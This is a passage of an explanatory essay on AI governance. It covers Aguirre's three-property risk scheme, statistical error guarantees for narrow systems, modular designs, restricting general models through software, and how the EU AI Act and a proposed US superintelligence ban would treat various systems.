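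### Three dangerous properties

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, mentioned at the start, locates the danger in the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. The essay proposes rules that get stricter with the number of properties in which a system is strong:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
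|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two properties | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Aguirre would prohibit any model above certain limits on computing power until an international agreement raised them.

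The essay's examples put a narrow, reliable system and a broad, unreliable one in the same row of the table. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. Neither would need more than a safety case, and the scheme doesn't compare how hard they would be for people to check. Its rules become stricter when a system gains another property, for example when a firm connects its chatbot to its bank.

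However, Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks with little supervision, even if it doesn't do so yet. A general system that only displays its answers is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it may not be by Aguirre's if a customer can turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Companies now routinely turn general-purpose assistants into agents, so many current assistants would arguably be strong in all three properties.

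*Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead, says that systems with two of the properties will take "major efforts to manage". Its answer to whether people can manage powerful tools at all is "a clear…maybe". It also concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

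The chapter's most specific demand is that any system with some autonomy come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. For some properties, such as whether a person can always shut the system down, Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that failure is impossible. AI has since become very good at producing proofs that a computer can check. But somebody still has to state the property exactly, and it is much easier to define "the program stops when someone presses this button" than "the summary leaves out nothing important".

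### Whether narrowness makes a guarantee possible

Aguirre points out that the scope and behaviour of narrow AI are predictable even when its results aren't. A chess program may make moves nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Guaranteeing this much takes almost no extra work with a narrow system. A mammogram program won't send a patient's records to the wrong address, because it has no way to send anything.

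The program's error rate is a separate matter and can only be established with data. If a system passes *n* independent tests without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that "normal" tags are wrong less than once in 5,000 times, a maker would therefore need about 15,000 examinations tagged "normal" with no errors, or more if there are a few errors. A screening programme can supply these examinations from its archive, along with the later diagnoses. The office manager asks roughly five tax questions a month, so collecting 15,000 would take 250 years. Someone else could write the test questions, but those questions would have to resemble the ones this manager will ask.

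A numerical guarantee holds only for cases like those in the test, so a clinic that buys new scanners has to test the AI again. Some narrow tasks also involve a very wide range of situations. *Engineering the future* acknowledges this about self-driving cars, whose nominally narrow task requires extensive knowledge of the world to perform reliably enough. Narrowness therefore makes a numerical guarantee much easier to obtain only if the task has a stable supply of cases with known answers.

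### Whether narrow parts make a checkable whole

Aguirre and Drexler both suggest combining limited components into highly capable systems. People might not understand how each component works, but they could see what passes between the components.

The office agent could consist of four programs. One reads an invoice, another matches it to an order, a third picks the tax rate, and a fourth prepares the payment. The manager can check the result of each step and, if the payment is wrong, find out which program made the error. If each program makes an error on at most 1% of invoices, then at most 4% of invoices will have an error at any step, even if the programs' errors are related.

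This depends on each program having the same error rate in the combined system as in its own tests. A program tested on clean orders may do worse on orders that another program has misread. It also depends on correct parts adding up to a correct whole, which sometimes doesn't happen. The program that reads invoices might write 4 March as 03/04, in the American order, and the payment program might read that as 3 April. The firm would then pay a month late, even though each program worked as tested.

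Such mismatches become harder to find as the system grows, because the number of possible pairings rises from six with four programs to 1,225 with 50. Aguirre also acknowledges that AI components could communicate more efficiently in ways that people can't follow, but wants developers to prioritize human understanding. The table of payment times suggests how much efficiency they may lose by doing so.

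A large enough collection of services is still a broad system to its user. A manager who can ask it for letters, contracts and tax advice has to check all three, and may know little about tax. The modular design helps maintainers trace errors, but it helps reviewers only if each part's output goes to someone who can judge it.

### Restricting a general model to one task

Most new systems start from a general model, so the practical question is often whether a firm can get the benefits of a narrow system by restricting a broad one. A firm can restrict a system in several ways, some stronger than others.

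The weakest way to narrow a general model is to instruct it to do only one job. Training it further on that job is stronger. *Engineering the future* suggests that a developer might spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks, so that general knowledge supports a specialised skill. But the same chapter notes that current methods of training models to behave as people want are not robust, and that people can get around them with modest effort. A restriction that exists only in the model's training or instructions therefore makes the model likely to keep to its job but can't guarantee that it will.

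A restriction in the surrounding software is firmer. Suppose the firm uses a general model only to sort invoices into 12 tax categories, and the accounting program accepts only a category name from the model. Whatever the model has learned about law, chemistry or computer hacking, it can make only 11 different mistakes on an invoice, and it can't delete a file or email a customer.

This brings several of the advantages of narrow systems described in earlier sections, even though the model can also do unrelated tasks. The firm can test the model on 3,000 old invoices that an accountant has already classified. If it gets them all right, its error rate on similar invoices is probably below 0.1%. The firm can reuse past mistakes as planted errors, and an accountant who sees the same kind of output every day can learn which invoices the model tends to get wrong.

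The restricted model still differs from a purpose-built program in other ways. The vendor may replace it with a new version, which the firm would have to test again. Its errors may also follow patterns seemingly unrelated to tax, such as the wording of a supplier's letterhead. And the accountant now reviews a system that is hardly ever wrong, which brings difficulties of attention and pay. Restricting a broad model replaces the problem of unfamiliar and unpredictable errors with that of rare ones, which seems worthwhile if an error means an incorrect tax category.

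The restriction is also easy to lift. A firm that has used the model to sort invoices for a year without trouble will be tempted to let it pay them, and this may take only a change of settings. If the firm had used a program that could only sort, it would have to buy another one to make the payments.

### Purpose and generality in the law

A law could make such restrictions last, but it would need to define what it restricts. The EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress define this in opposite ways.

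The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The duty to design for human oversight, described at the start, applies to high-risk systems. A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, such as being a safety component of a regulated product or serving one of eight listed areas, which include employment. The duty doesn't cover a general assistant that drafts letters, even if it is often wrong.

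That can change if someone uses the assistant for something else. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a firm that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. If an office manager starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, the firm could become responsible for how well people can oversee a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

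The oversight duty hasn't changed, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's timetable, updated on 21 October 2026, confirms the dates given earlier. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers who meet these standards can presume they comply with the law, but there is no official standard yet for adequate human oversight. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only bought time.

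The American bill, by contrast, uses generality as its first criterion for a ban. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

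The summary's definition doesn't require autonomy, so the ban would cover Karnofsky's tool-AGI even if it only displayed answers. The table compares how the two laws would treat some of the systems discussed so far.

| System | EU duty to design for human oversight | Proposed US ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram program | Probably, from August 2028 | No |
| General assistant that drafts letters | No | Only if it matches people across a broad range of tasks |
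| The same assistant, ranking job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | Same condition |
| Air defence system | No, because the Act exempts military AI | Not for its breadth |
| Tool-AGI that only displays answers | Depends on its purpose | Yes |

Neither law takes into account how often reviewers miss a system's errors. The EU rule comes closer, because it requires providers to consider whether people can understand and question the output. But it applies to a list of settings where an error would do most harm, and a broad assistant can cause serious harm in settings not on the list. The American ban would cover a broad system whatever people use it for, but not a narrow system whose reviewer is distracted.

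The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Sanders and Casar introduced it in September, when Cappelletti reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026).
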